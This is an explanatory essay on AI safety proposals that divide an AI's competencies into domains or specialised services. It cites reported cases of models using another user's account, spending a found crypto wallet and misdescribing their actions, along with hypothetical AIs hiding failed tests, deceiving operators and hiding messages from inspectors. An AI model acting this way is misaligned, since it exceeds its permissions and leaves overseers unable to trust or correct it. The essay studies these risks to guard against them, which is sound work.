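# Dividing an AI's competencies into domains to limit its goals

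## Goals, subgoals and domains inside an AI

Some proposals for making AI safe would divide a system's competencies into separate domains, so that it cannot pursue a goal in one domain using competencies from all the others. A competency is anything the system can do or reason about well, such as chemistry, programming or predicting people. For example, an AI that designs machine parts would reason about forces and materials without also reasoning about the people who will read its report. In one version, which the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls domaining, a limited AI should learn only what its task needs and search mostly within one domain at a time. The literature on the proposal is small and consists mostly of forum essays, and researchers ran most of the relevant experiments for other purposes.

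A domain is a body of knowledge and methods that relate mostly to one another and less to anything outside it. Arbital's *Distances between cognitive domains*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives nearly the same definition but includes the word "allegedly", because people disagree about whether knowledge really comes in such compact units. LessWrong's glossary entry *Cognitive domain* uses the term more loosely, for any subject matter or class of problems. Its example is a robotic car, which operates in the domain of driving legally and safely in a city, while the part that plots the route may operate in the domain of finding low-weight paths through a graph. One domain can therefore sit inside another. One way to compare two domains is to ask how much more a system good at one would have to learn to be good at the other.

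### How a goal produces subgoals

Suppose the operators of a laboratory machine ask an AI to design a gripper for it, with two fingers that pick up glass vials and set them down. The AI knows mechanics, materials chemistry, computer systems and its operators' psychology. The fingers must press a wet vial hard enough to stop it slipping but lightly enough not to crack it. Meeting that requirement becomes a subgoal, something a system pursues because it helps to reach another goal. It leads to further subgoals, such as finding a softer pad and then a polymer for the pad that survives the laboratory's solvents. Choosing the polymer takes the work from mechanics into materials chemistry, and nobody would object, since the task requires it.

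A subgoal need not resemble the goal it serves, because it only has to raise the chance of success. If an AI's goal involves grippers, many useful subgoals may have nothing to do with them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro built a well-known argument on this in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He identified several tendencies that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, and called them drives, meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

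Omohundro's standard illustration, worked out at some length in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. If someone unplugs the robot, it wins no more games, so preventing that becomes a subgoal. More computing power would improve its play, and money would pay for chess books and tutors. If someone changed its goal to include checkers, it would play less chess, so it has a reason to resist the change. The goal of winning at chess gives it no reason to avoid breaking into computers or robbing banks to get these things. In a conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro said that it makes no difference whether engineers build the system from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. The argument requires only that the system take the actions most likely to accomplish its goal.

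The argument is usually called the instrumental convergence thesis, a name given by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) states that some things increase the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom listed survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He also attached conditions that summaries tend to omit. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more knowledge, and an agent that can't easily get resources may find them not worth the effort.

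### The argument as a theorem

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the part of the argument about resources into mathematics. Their model splits the world into n regions. Region i has a state sᵢ, and the agent's utility, the number that measures how well its goal has fared, is a sum over the regions:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one. An action may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent follows a strategy that ends with the highest achievable U. It is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ is the same whatever happens there.

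Suppose region i offers a "cheap lunch", a course of action that preserves the resources it uses and yields new ones. Let u be the highest total value the agent can get in the other regions without taking resources from region i. If the new resources would make possible a plan for the other regions worth more than u, and the cheap lunch uses only resources that the plan leaves idle, then every optimal strategy takes resources from region i. This is because a strategy that leaves region i alone gets at most u elsewhere, the plan gets more, and region i contributes the same constant either way. A further theorem covers an agent that is not quite indifferent to region i. If the best and worst states of region i differ in value by Δuᵢ, the conclusion still holds when the plan is worth more than u + Δuᵢ, so a slight preference about a region may not stop the agent from taking its resources.

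Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world in which every region is a string of zeros and ones. The agent can burn a digit, which permanently ruins it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit to flip a digit. Its utility is the number of ones, weighted by region. If one region has weight zero and enough zeros remain elsewhere, every optimal strategy burns all, or all but one, of that region's digits.

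Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe the model's limits. The agent is a perfect maximizer and so "more or less omniscient", and because it stands outside the world it acts on, the model can represent computing power and self-preservation only crudely. Two other features matter for dividing an AI's competencies into domains. The regions are parts of the world, not bodies of knowledge, and the agent considers every region at once when it compares all feasible strategies. If a system's search left out region i, the system would not find the cheap lunch, and the theorem would not apply to that system. The paper ends with the related question of whether the field should aim for powerful agents or for tools with "limited autonomy and domain of action".

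Philosophers have since questioned the thesis itself. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, objects that theorems of this kind assume a good deal about the agent's goals and surroundings. Using a more general framework, he finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power serves most goals, but the claim often predicts little, because we can't always tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its final goals. The prediction is firmer for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), J. Dmitri Gallow's analysis still finds a bias toward choices that leave more choices open later, but none toward self-preservation. These objections weaken the claim that almost every goal leads to the same few subgoals more than they weaken the case for separating domains. That case requires only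 that ordinary goals sometimes lead a system to means far outside the domain where the goals arose.

### Two chains out of mechanics

With the gripper, one such chain starts from the shape of the fingers. The AI tests each candidate shape by simulating the stresses in the glass, and the more shapes it can simulate, the better the one it will find. So far the chain involves only mechanics. But more simulations need more processors, so the chain extends into computer systems: how the laboratory's cluster allocates machines, which accounts have large quotas, and how to get into them. An AI that knows these things can request more computing time, or it can run its jobs under somebody else's idle account. In the theorem's terms, that account is a "cheap lunch" in a region to which the goal is indifferent.

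Another chain of subgoals starts because the operators must approve the design before anyone builds it. The AI could win approval by designing a better gripper, which keeps the work inside mechanics. The chain crosses into psychology once the AI plans around what would persuade these particular operators. Clear drawings would help, and so would leaving out the test in which the pads slipped. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention a more serious form of the same incentive, in which a system may have reason to deceive its operators so that they do not correct a mistake they made in specifying its goal.

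An AI recruits a competency when it uses it for a goal that arose in another domain, as it does with its knowledge of computers in one chain and of people in the other. Cross-domain search makes this possible by looking for plans that use means from every domain the system knows. Neither crossing is harmful in itself, since a request for computing time and a clear drawing are both welcome, but harmful means become available along with the harmless ones. It is not obvious whether a good designer could do without the harmful ones. Arbital's list of questions on which researchers are likely to disagree includes whether an AI with superhuman skill at designing cars must also think about most of what it would take to understand and manipulate human psychology.

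Current systems sometimes follow chains like these. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) placed ten models in simulated office workspaces, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. One task was to submit a training job to a computing cluster before a deadline, and the shortcut was to use someone else's account, which had higher privileges. The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). When the experimenters blocked the official procedure, the count rose from 4 runs in 210 to 37 in 210. The count fell when the shortcut was permitted but no longer useful, as one would expect if the models took shortcuts partly because they helped with the task. In some final reports, the models also misdescribed what had happened, in one case calling an unauthorized transfer of credits "finance-approved".

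The behavior varied by model and task. Two models produced 57 of the 86 cases, and two others produced none. The computing-cluster task and three other tasks together accounted for only 13. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no evidence of coherent planning against the users and do not treat the false reports as proof of deliberate deception.

OpenAI disclosed a case outside such a benchmark. On June 26, 2026, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026), one of the company's models found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not supplied and used it for a purchase that its task required. In its recorded reasoning, the model considered whether it had permission, then treated the wallet details as usable because they were public. Dent's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* (2026) apparently describes the same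 incident. The model was given a coding task and used means from outside that domain to do it.

### Task, knowledge, search and effects

Designers who want to prevent this can limit four things. They can limit the task, by asking for one gripper that meets a specification rather than the best possible one. They can limit the AI's knowledge, so that it never learns to predict its operators. They can limit the search for plans, so that an AI that knows psychology does not use it to find ways to finish a gripper. Or they can limit the AI's effects on the world, for instance by running it on a machine with no network connection.

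A modest task doesn't necessarily limit the resources an AI acquires. Bostrom considers an agent whose goal is "to make 32 paperclips". After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they all meet the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if the agent loses nothing by using resources and no other action has higher expected utility, it keeps checking and acquiring more resources. A gripper with a fixed specification can lead to the same behavior, because the agent can always test it once more.

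Limits on an AI's effects face a different difficulty. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro considered putting barriers around a system to stop it from modifying itself, and argued that an intelligent system would treat any barrier as one more problem to solve. The gripper designer, which has no network connection, would then look for a way around that restriction. This is a conjecture about very capable systems and no reason to give the designer a connection, but it explains the interest in limits that act earlier, before a plan exists.

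Proposals to divide an AI's competencies mainly limit either its knowledge or its search for plans. An AI that never learned psychology cannot use it to pursue approval, but it also cannot use it where the task would benefit, for example in judging how a tired technician will load vials. Limiting the search keeps that knowledge available for the task, but the safeguard then depends entirely on the limit holding.

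### Parameters and training

Both kinds of limit have to work with the way engineers build current AI systems. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It turns its input, such as a piece of text, into a list of numbers. Each layer in turn multiplies the numbers it receives by parameters, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function, and the last layer produces the output. Before training, the parameters are mostly random and the output is useless. Training compares the output with a target, or scores it, and expresses the error as a single number, the loss L. Backpropagation then calculates, for each parameter, how L would change if that parameter rose slightly, and the training program moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers L. The simplest version of this rule is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where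 θ stands for all the parameters and η for the step size. Training a large model takes a great many such steps.

These steps change how a system handles subgoals as well as what it can do. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave the same 76 prompts to 16 versions of a model with about seven billion parameters, saved at different points in its training. They used another model to judge whether each answer contained reasoning of the kind Omohundro and Bostrom described, such as ways to evade shutdown or hide unwanted behavior. The share of such answers was 25.0% after the model had learned to imitate example answers. It peaked at 46.1% early in a later stage of training, which rewarded answers that a program could check, and fell to 11.8% by the end. The 46.1% figure is doubtful, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55%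 of the answers at that point, compared with 88% at the end.

A programmer who wrote the gripper designer by hand would know which file calculates stresses and which one, if any, predicts people, but a trained network has no such files. It learns its competencies, and one training text can shift parameters throughout the network. A laboratory manual, for example, teaches it some chemistry, some mechanics and something about how technicians behave in the same update. Nobody has labeled where each competency is stored, so an engineer who wants to remove the psychology and keep the mechanics has no list of parameters to delete.

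## Keeping each search inside one domain

Yudkowsky's domaining principle is about what a system should learn and where it should look for plans. It first appeared in 2022 in an online novel he was writing with a coauthor, and a reader reposted the passage in 2023 on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. In the novel, an advanced civilization has worked out the theory of a deliberately limited AI so that it could build one quickly if it ever had to. Domaining is one of more than a dozen principles it lists for such an AI.

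Shortly before publishing the list, Yudkowsky challenged forum readers to write a better one, in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (Yudkowsky 2022). A corrigible AI lets its operators correct it or shut it down and does not work against them. The AI he had in mind carries out a single task, or one class of tasks, without destroying the world. He remarked that ideas at this level, such as limiting an AI's impact, had always seemed easy to propose and harder to solve. The same applies to domaining, which he offers as one layer of protection among many, without a method for building it.

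Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes this kind of system more fully. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that is competent across a wide range of subjects. Users give a task-directed AGI a series of orders, and it can complete each one with a bounded amount of effort and resources. It needs only enough ability for the task at hand, so its designers can limit it. An AI that pursued long-term goals on its own would presumably improve itself as far as it could. According to the article, building a task-directed AGI instead might reduce the safety problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

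The gripper task is bounded if the operators ask for one gripper that meets a specification, by a set date and with a fixed number of simulations. A related principle on Yudkowsky's list is that the AI should stop searching once it has an adequate solution. This is meant to prevent the endless rechecking in Bostrom's paperclip example.

### Two limits and the reason for them

Domaining means limiting an AI's knowledge to what its task needs and keeping most of its searches inside one domain. Yudkowsky's reason for limiting search is that many of the dangers come from reasoning across domains. In his example, an AI that is working out how to build a tool for manipulating molecules should not be reasoning about its operators at the same time.

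The two limits can back each other up. If the task requires some knowledge of people, the limit on search still keeps that knowledge out of most planning. If a search goes outside its domain, an AI that has learned little about other domains will find less there. Neither limit requires designers to foresee a particular harmful plan.

Domaining deliberately removes a large part of the AI's ability. According to the LessWrong Wiki, Yudkowsky defines intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimization, meaning the capacity to steer the world toward a goal using means from many domains. Domaining makes sense only if the task can be done without the capacity it removes.

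### How many plans the limit excludes

Suppose, for illustration, that the gripper designer knows four domains (mechanics, materials chemistry, computer systems and its operators' psychology) and ten methods in each. A plan is a sequence of five steps, each step uses one method, and methods can repeat. An unrestricted search has 40 choices at every step, so it covers 40⁵ = 102,400,000 plans. A search inside one domain covers 10⁵ = 100,000 plans, about a thousandth as many.

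With k equally large domains and n steps, the restriction leaves 1 in kⁿ plans, so it excludes a larger share as plans grow longer. For ten-step plans and the same four domains, it leaves about one in a million. Removing only psychology would leave 30⁵ = 24,300,000 of the five-step plans, because about 76% of the original plans use psychology at least once.

Yudkowsky's argument depends on harmful plans being more common among those that cross domains, and these counts can't show whether they are. A plan within one domain may also be dangerous, since a search limited to chemistry could choose a pad that gives off a toxic vapor. The restriction also excludes useful plans, such as any that combine a new finger shape with a softer polymer. If the designers allow both mechanics and chemistry, the search covers 20⁵ = 3,200,000 plans, or 1 in 32 of the original number.

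### Listing what the AI may use

Yudkowsky recommends whitelisting for every boundary in the system, including the bounds on a search. Under this approach, designers list what they allow and exclude everything else, instead of listing forbidden methods.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains the preference with an imaginary AI whose goal is human happiness. As the AI grows more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, and it turns to cocaine. They penalize every prohibited drug, and it starts to research a new one. Further patches lead it to consider paying people to administer heroin, and then advertising to persuade people to take it voluntarily. When a penalty rules out the highest-scoring plan, X, the next best plan is often some X′ that differs from X just enough to escape the penalty, because most of what made X score well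 is still true of X′.

The problem arises only when the system searches for whatever satisfies some criterion, its designers can't fully state what they value, and the domain is too complicated for them to list every plan similar to the one they forbid. Tic-tac-toe is simple enough that anyone can check all nine squares and confirm that no other square works like the center. A computing cluster is far too complicated for such a check. If the operators forbid the gripper designer to use a colleague's account, it might persuade the colleague to submit its jobs, or mark its own jobs as urgent. A search restricted to a list of methods from mechanics and materials chemistry contains none of these plans.

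A mistake in a whitelist also tends to do less harm than one in a blacklist. If designers forget to forbid something, a harmful plan stays available, but if they forget to allow a useful method, the gripper is just worse than it could have been until somebody adds it. This advantage disappears when an item on the whitelist is broader than the designers realized. For example, "running simulations" might include everything an AI could do to get more machines to run them on.

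In a comment on Arbital's entry, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, agreed with the basic point but doubted that reasonable people would build a system that maximizes something subject to a string of ad hoc exceptions. But Yudkowsky's recommendation applies beyond that design, because any system that searches hard can exploit a gap in a list of prohibitions.

### Keeping detailed models of people out

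Under another companion principle, the most important thing to leave off a whitelist is modeling other minds in enough detail to predict them accurately. Yudkowsky calls this principle behaviorism, after the school of psychology that studied behavior without reference to mental states. The chief worry in the novel is that an AI that reasons about hostile minds elsewhere in the universe might conclude that they are simulating it, and start to act as they would wish.

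Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, give a more ordinary reason. They imagine an AI that designs a transit system for a new city, and people who evaluate the design in a trial before using it. If the AI knows a lot about transit and nothing about people, a design that looks good to the evaluators probably is good. If it can also predict accurately what people will approve of, it may have tailored the design to win their approval. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material, which makes a high score weaker evidence of what the student knows. They also point out that a small change, such as a programming error, could turn a system that accurately models people into one that uses those models to manipulate them.

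They acknowledge that avoiding such models is difficult. A transit system is for people, so its designer has to know something about them, and even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever set them. The gripper designer must know how large a technician's hand is. Behaviorism permits such knowledge, because Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* defines it as keeping an AI from modeling minds in more detail than a whitelisted class of models allows.

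It is harder to say how engineers would enforce this limit. One approach in Arbital's entry requires a reliable way to tell when the AI is modeling a human, or something that humans have partly affected. Another has human monitors approve each new subject before the AI may think about it. If the monitors never approve strategies for manipulating programmers, that might provide most of the protection needed, provided that the AI doesn't get around the list of approved subjects. But the monitors would have to keep up with an AI that might try to open a new subject involving people every second.

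Yudkowsky (2015), in *Epistemic exclusion*, describes a deeper obstacle to keeping an AI from knowing one particular thing, which is that most facts are linked to many others. Building a good mathematician that never knows whether 333 is prime would require stopping it from noticing that 333 is 3 × 111, and perhaps from adding up the digits. An AI under pressure to predict everything else well might construct something that is not technically a model of the excluded subject but serves the same purpose. The gripper designer could do this with a file of past designs marked "approved" or "rejected". By learning which features go with approval, it would acquire a rough model of its operators without being taught psychology. Yudkowsky adds that a practical exclusion need not be perfect, only good enough to serve its purpose.

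The forum essay *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* suggests that an AI that can change itself might notice that it cannot think about certain minds, suspect that an enemy put the block there, and remove it. The essay rests on a single imagined scenario, and its author concedes that there are obvious objections to generalizing from it. The scenario also requires an AI that can inspect and rewrite its own thinking, which designers of a limited system would have strong reason to prevent.

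Christiano doubts that the restriction is worthwhile. In a comment on Arbital's entry, he wrote that it would be shocking if people accepted such a large loss of effectiveness for the sake of safety. He also finds it hard to imagine a system that is safe until it starts thinking about people. If a system did become unsafe at that point, he thinks something would be deeply wrong with it and would probably cause harm some other way. This second objection is more serious for domaining, because it implies that the separation hides a fault without fixing it. Yudkowsky could accept that and still want the separation, since he proposes it for a system that its builders know is imperfect.

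### Checkers that do not shape the plan

An AI that knows nothing about people and considers only its own task will miss some harms. Yudkowsky proposes putting safety questions to separate components. One component finds a solution, and another answers a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether it will have effects over the next year. A "yes" warns the operators, and the first component never uses the answer to adjust its output.

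Because the checker builds nothing, Yudkowsky would let it consider longer periods than the searcher can. The same reasoning would let it consider subjects that the searcher must leave alone. The gripper's checker might use information about how tired technicians behave at the end of a shift, but only to answer whether somebody is likely to get a finger caught. A divided system could therefore draw on dangerous knowledge without planning with it. The AI safety researcher Max Harms objects that a checker without access to the searcher's reasoning may miss things that a single system would notice.

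The checker's answers have to stay out of the search. Otherwise, the search selects for plans that pass the check, which can include plans that exploit the checker's mistakes as well as safe ones. Keeping the components apart reduces this pressure but does not remove it. Kumar and Garrabrant observe that people who reject a flawed design will usually modify the system and try again, so the process drifts toward designs that fool the inspectors. They consider this drift weaker than the effect of a system that itself optimizes against a model of its inspectors.

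Repeated attempts alone can get a harmful design past a fairly good checker. Suppose that a checker catches 95% of harmful designs, that its checks are independent, and that a faulty searcher proposes only harmful designs. If the operators respond to every warning by asking for another design, the chance that at least one harmful design has passed after n attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 5% after the first attempt and 51% after the fourteenth. Someone therefore has to look for the cause of a warning.

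### The gripper under all four principles

Together, the four principles would change how the gripper is designed in roughly this way. The operators whitelist mechanics and materials chemistry, and limit the AI to 1,000 simulations. They describe the people who will use the gripper only through measurements in the specification, such as the width of a gloved hand. The AI reports on a fixed form with a line for every test.

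The mechanics search begins with the forces on a vial of weight W held by friction between two fingers. If each finger presses with force N, and μ is the coefficient of friction between pad and glass, the vial stays up when 2μN ≥ W. A full 20-gram vial weighs about 0.2 newtons. If the operators allow each finger at most 0.5 newtons of force, μ must be at least 0.2 on wet glass. The chemistry search takes this number and the list of solvents as inputs, and it can return a polymer and its stiffness without any information about what the polymer is for.

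Both of the earlier chains of subgoals now stop early. When the 1,000 simulations run out, the AI submits the best adequate shape it has found, because it has no method for getting into another account. It has no model of the operators, so it can't work out what would persuade them, and the form doesn't let it omit the test in which the pads slipped. The checker then judges whether the pads will shed particles into the vials within a year. If it says yes, an engineer examines the polymer.

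This is how the arrangement should work if every part works as intended. Much of the protection comes from the specification and the form, which people had to write. They could write these because a gripper is simple to specify. The principle is harder to apply when the operators cannot say in advance which facts about people matter.

### What the principle leaves open

Yudkowsky does not say who decides where one domain ends and another begins. One way to have a program draw the boundaries comes from automated planning, the branch of computer science that finds sequences of actions to reach a goal. *Factored planning* (Amir and Engelhardt, 2003) describes a method that divides a planning problem into a tree of subdomains, so that neighboring subdomains interact as little as possible. The division is meant to make planning faster. The time needed grows only linearly with the size of the whole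 problem, though in the worst case it grows exponentially with the size of the largest subdomain and the interaction between subdomains. *Factored planning: How, when, and when not* (Brafman and Domshlak, 2006) took up the still-open questions of how best to divide a problem and whether dividing it helps at all.

A division that makes planning fast may not make it safe. Writing a report and predicting how its readers will respond interact heavily, so a program that minimizes interaction between subdomains might well put them in the same one, while designers who care about safety would want to separate them. A participant in the 2022 discussion suggested testing the separation by measuring how little a system's training carries over to unrelated tasks.

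The words "most of its searches" leave a second gap. If the gripper designer ran 10,000 small searches and 99% stayed inside one domain, 100 would still cross a boundary, and one would be enough to find the colleague's idle account. These exceptions are hard to eliminate because somebody or something has to decide that mechanics needs help from chemistry. The operators could approve each crossing, or the whitelist could include the pairs of domains that may be combined, but Yudkowsky's text specifies neither.

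Dividing a search into domains does not by itself exclude any plan, so how results pass between domains matters just as much. Amir and Engelhardt's planner works on subdomains separately, yet it is complete, meaning that it finds a plan whenever one exists. In the earlier illustration, a search for three steps in mechanics and another for two steps in chemistry examine 10³ + 10² = 1,100 partial plans between them, but their results can combine into any of 100,000 full plans. If a third search covered psychology and all three exchanged results freely, each could supply part of a plan that domaining was meant to exclude.

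In reply to Yudkowsky's challenge, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit proposed strong incentives for internal modularity, with interpretable messages between the modules. A module is a part of a system whose components interact strongly with one another and only weakly with the rest. If mechanics and chemistry were separate modules that communicated only in terms people can read, a request for a friction coefficient of at least 0.2 would look normal to an inspector, but a request for a pad in the head of the laboratory's preferred color would stand out.

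Kulveit's one-line proposal does not describe the incentives. They would presumably be a term in the training loss that penalizes traffic between modules, or messages that people cannot interpret. This term would compete with the rest of the loss, which rewards doing the task well, so training would push toward mixing the domains wherever that helped. Training might also favor messages that look plain to an inspector but carry hidden information, for instance encoded in the last decimal places of a friction coefficient.

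## Assembling capable systems from specialized parts

Domaining starts with one system and restricts what it learns and where it searches. The alternative is to build many specialized systems and connect them, so that the whole has broad abilities but no part pursues a broad goal. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, is the main advocate of this approach. If the laboratory used this approach for its gripper, one system would propose finger shapes, another would choose polymers and a third would talk to the operators, and none would need the others' competencies.

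### Learning ability without knowledge

In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) assumes that AI systems can already improve other AI systems quickly and without obvious limit, that nobody understands their contents, and that people will use them anyway because they are so useful. Nobody knows how to control a superintelligent agent (one far more capable than any human), so Drexler looks for a way to get superintelligent answers to particular problems in the meantime.

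His method relies on the difference between being able to learn something and knowing it. Infants can learn any language but know no words, and they couldn't deduce the words, because logic doesn't determine whether the people around them speak Chinese or English. Most of history and biology is contingent in the same way, so a learner has to get it from outside. Mathematics and logic aren't contingent, and even a very compact learner would presumably contain some of both.

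Distillation exploits this difference. Engineers give a capable AI the job of rewriting an AI system so that its description is as short as possible (MDL stands for "minimum description length"). The new version must still pass a set of tests, but it takes them only after studying a suitable curriculum. In symbols, the rewriting looks for the system A that solves

minimize ℓ(A) subject to P(A) ≥ p

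where ℓ(A) is the length of A's description, P(A) is its test score after studying and p is the score it needs. A stored vocabulary increases ℓ without raising P, because the curriculum would have taught those words anyway, so the shortest version leaves it out. It also leaves out any detailed plan for acting on the outside world, since such a plan has to contain facts about that world. A hostile system might weave a plan into parts that it needs for learning. Drexler's answer is that the rewriting AI would build fresh, compact parts that do the same work, and could discard a needlessly complicated structure without anyone having to understand it.

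The result is a strong learner that knows very little. Engineers then control what information it receives, which Drexler calls knowledge metering. They make several copies and train each on an audited curriculum for one specialty. One copy studies stresses in glass and another studies polymers, and neither receives anything about people. It is hard to judge what a copy could infer from its curriculum. No amount of physics would reveal the operators' names, but Drexler admits it may be extraordinarily hard to say what a system could infer from samples of everyday knowledge. After training, engineers can distill each specialist again to remove whatever its specialty does not use, including the ability to learn.

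A designer that worked for the same laboratory for years could also learn a good deal about its operators from the orders they placed. To prevent this, engineers save a copy of the system's state, called a checkpoint, and start every task from that copy, which erases whatever the system learned during the last task. This erases useful discoveries too, so Drexler adds a catalog, in which a separate component stores new designs that perform well. The next gripper design can then build on the last one without any record of who ordered it.

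This approach requires an AI that distills faithfully. Drexler assumes that systems will be able to improve other systems before they become dangerous agents, or that engineers can return to an earlier checkpoint and make that possible. The approach also requires that a system that starts with almost no knowledge can learn well. This remains a hypothesis, because current language models get much of their general ability from training on very broad text.

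### An engineering department made of specialists

Drexler's worked example is an engineering system that closely fits the gripper case. The operators talk to a "chat-and-sketch bot" equipped with knowledge of their language, their preferences and enough engineering to discuss what they want. The bot does no engineering itself. It passes diagrams and tables to a second component, which turns them into a formal physical description of the task. Working without access to the operators' words, design generators then propose candidates and evaluators test them in simulation. Another component translates the results back for the operators.

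This arrangement would cut the chain of subgoals that led from mechanics into psychology, provided that the formal description contains nothing else. *Bounded AI might be viable*, an essay by Mateusz of the research group Convergence Analysis, describes a more fanciful version. Developers would translate a scientific corpus into Sumerian and train a scientist AI only on the translation. A weaker system would translate the scientist's output into English, but only if the content was medical research. The scientist could not manipulate its users without first tricking the translator, and if it escaped, any modern text in Sumerian would reveal the escape. However, the scientist would still know everything in the corpus.

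Drexler does not claim that such arrangements are inherently safe. Safe components can form a risky system, and he notes that tasks relating means to ends fall on a continuum that includes both circuit design and strategic planning.

### Services and bounded tasks

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) extends the idea from engineering to everything AI might do, in a model Drexler calls comprehensive AI services. A service is a bounded task, such as translating a text, that an AI system does for a client with limited resources and time. Some services develop new services, so the collection could eventually cover any task people want done. Drexler regards such a collection as general intelligence, although no single system in it needs to be general or to pursue goals of its own.

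By 2019 Drexler had also changed his mind about how much limits on knowledge matter. A good translation system needs to know about human motives, sports, history and technical subjects, yet it only turns one text into another. He therefore keeps knowledge metering as an option but relies more on limiting the task.

Bounded tasks are supposed to prevent wide subgoals because survival, money and power mostly help with goals that extend into the future. A system whose goal is to translate one sentence gains nothing from existing next week. Drexler adds that developers can penalize a system for the computation it uses during optimization. Planning that does not help with the task then lowers the system's score, and stronger optimization removes more of this planning.

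A charge for resources would also stop the endless rechecking in Bostrom's paperclip example. Suppose a correct gripper is worth 1, a new design has a 10% chance of a fault, and each round of testing and repair halves that chance. Round n then adds 0.1/2ⁿ in expected value. If the charge is 0.001 per round, the system stops after six rounds, because the seventh would add only about 0.0008.

A penalty on resource use works only if it covers the right resources. If it counts the designer's own processor time but not a colleague's, using the colleague's idle account carries no penalty. Short tasks remove the reason to accumulate power over years, but a bounded task may still reward a shortcut that uses means from another domain, as one did for the OpenAI model that paid with a cryptocurrency wallet it had found.

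Drexler's claim that optimization strips out unneeded abilities is also less convincing now in one respect. He wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. Today a single language model can do both, because its developers found it worthwhile to train one system for many tasks.

He has a more specific answer to the worry that an adviser will manipulate the people who approve its advice. Suppose that the gripper designer can submit a sound design with an honest report, or a weaker design with a flattering one:

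| | Chance of approval | Chance that the gripper works if built | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Flattering report | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

If developers score the system by the working grippers that result, they reward the product, and the flattering report scores higher. If they score it by how well the design would work if built, approval no longer affects the score, and the honest report scores higher, 0.90 to 0.80. Drexler warns that competition may undo this, since developers whose systems give appealing advice will attract more customers.

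### Strong in one field and weak elsewhere

Mateusz's early 2025 essay applies similar limits to a system that acts on its own. A bounded AI can have large effects within a chosen field, but its effects outside that field stay small, and its operators can interrupt it before any damage becomes unacceptable. Its capabilities must therefore be uneven, strong enough in some respects to make it worth having but too weak in others for it to get around its limits.

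For each application, Mateusz lists the capabilities a system needs and those it must not have. For example, an AI laboratory assistant that searches for drugs has to understand the literature and design experiments on cells. It must not model human psychology well or know enough computer engineering to copy itself elsewhere. A person or a conventional program checks every experiment for safety before the assistant runs it. The less certain operators are about what a system can do, the more its safety depends on their interrupting it, which works only if they notice trouble in time.

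The lists are less convincing where the useful and dangerous capabilities are nearly the same. Mateusz's programming agent must be good at writing software but unable to introduce vulnerabilities deliberately. However, anyone who can write secure code knows what insecure code looks like. Mateusz calls fields high-risk when the two kinds of capability are hard to separate, such as medical research and safety-critical software. He also rules out using a bounded AI to automate AI safety research as a whole, because nobody understands that field well enough to set the bounds.

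Mateusz cites AlphaFold as evidence that uneven capability profiles are possible, since it predicts the structures of proteins but has no evident way to cause a global catastrophe. He also cites lapses in the language models of the time, including one model that could answer doctoral-level questions but played tic-tac-toe badly. Those lapses are weak evidence, because no one designed them and newer models are far more capable. He leaves open whether any range of capabilities is both very useful and safe.

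### Dividing an agent by function

Designers can also divide an agent by function instead of by subject. An agent needs goals, an understanding of its situation, the capacity to plan and the means to act. In a person these are hard to separate, but people often get some of them from somebody else:

| Arrangement | The client provides | The other party provides |
|---|---|---|
| A coach advises a client | Goals, knowledge of the situation, action | Planning |
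| A doctor runs tests and prescribes treatment at home | Goals, action | Knowledge of the situation, planning |
| An employee builds a website to a brief | Goals, the overall plan | Detailed planning, local knowledge, action |
| An executor carries out a will | Goals | Everything else |

AI systems could fill any of these roles. The operators might set the goals and control the gripper themselves, and get only plans from the AI. Software would connect the parts, passing each one a description of the goal or the situation in a form it can use.

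Dividing a system by function does not separate domains, since a component that only plans may still draw on chemistry, computers and psychology at once. But that component has no goal of its own and no way to carry out the plan. People can plan for goals they don't share, as when a homeowner works out how a burglar would get in. It is less clear that developers could train a very strong planner without accidentally giving it some goals, which could then distort its plans.

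### The planner that reunites the parts

The weakest point of all these proposals is the planner, the person or system that must decide which specialists to use, in what order and for what purpose. AI safety researcher Richard Ngo makes this objection in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). Combining services for new tasks seems to require a broad understanding of the world, and carrying out a complex plan may take a long time. A planner trained to do this would be neither narrow nor short-lived. If it also had goals, it could use all the services to pursue them.

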